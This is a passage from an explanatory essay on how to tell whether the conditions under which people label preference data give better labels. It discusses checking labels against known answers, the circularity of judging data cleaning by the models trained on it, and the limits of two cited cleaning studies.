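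Developers can check labels about facts against known answers and later outcomes, which avoids the circularity of judging feedback conditions by whether they produce labels the developer likes. If the slower labels identify the correct dose more often, it doesn't matter whether the developer likes them. A developer can also commit in advance to a reason for choosing a condition, for instance that raters should see the web pages an answer relies on, and then accept the resulting labels whichever way they go. The reason doesn't depend on the result because it concerns what raters need in order to judge.

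The objection still partly holds for values. There is no answer key for how much comfort a frightened speaker should get, and conditions that improve factual accuracy may not improve judgements of tone. Publishing the labels collected under several defensible conditions at least lets other people see how much the labels depend on the choice of conditions.

### Does acting on the tests improve trained models?

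The evidence on this question is thin and mostly indirect. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods for cleaning preference data and reports that smaller, cleaner datasets can outperform larger, noisier ones, which suggests that more labels do not always make up for worse ones. Removing suspect labels worked better than reversing them, but the benefit of each cleaning method varied with the dataset, the model and the training method.

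It also faces the circularity problem. The study had no record of which labels were correct, so it evaluated each cleaning method by the model trained on the cleaned labels. A better model suggests that the cleaning helped, but doesn't show how many correct labels were removed. If an AI judge scores the final model, cleaning might even raise the score just by removing labels that this judge would have disagreed with.

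*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the clear preferences in response to a repeat test. Its results can't show that this was an improvement, because it dropped the slight preferences from the test data as well as the training data, and the remaining pairs were probably easier to predict.

The results from the delivery game and the shopping chatbots are more encouraging, because changing the feedback conditions improved the trained systems and researchers could measure the improvement without asking the raters. *Clean First, Align Later* suggests a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. Before training a model, researchers could then count how many of the labels that a test rejects are wrong.
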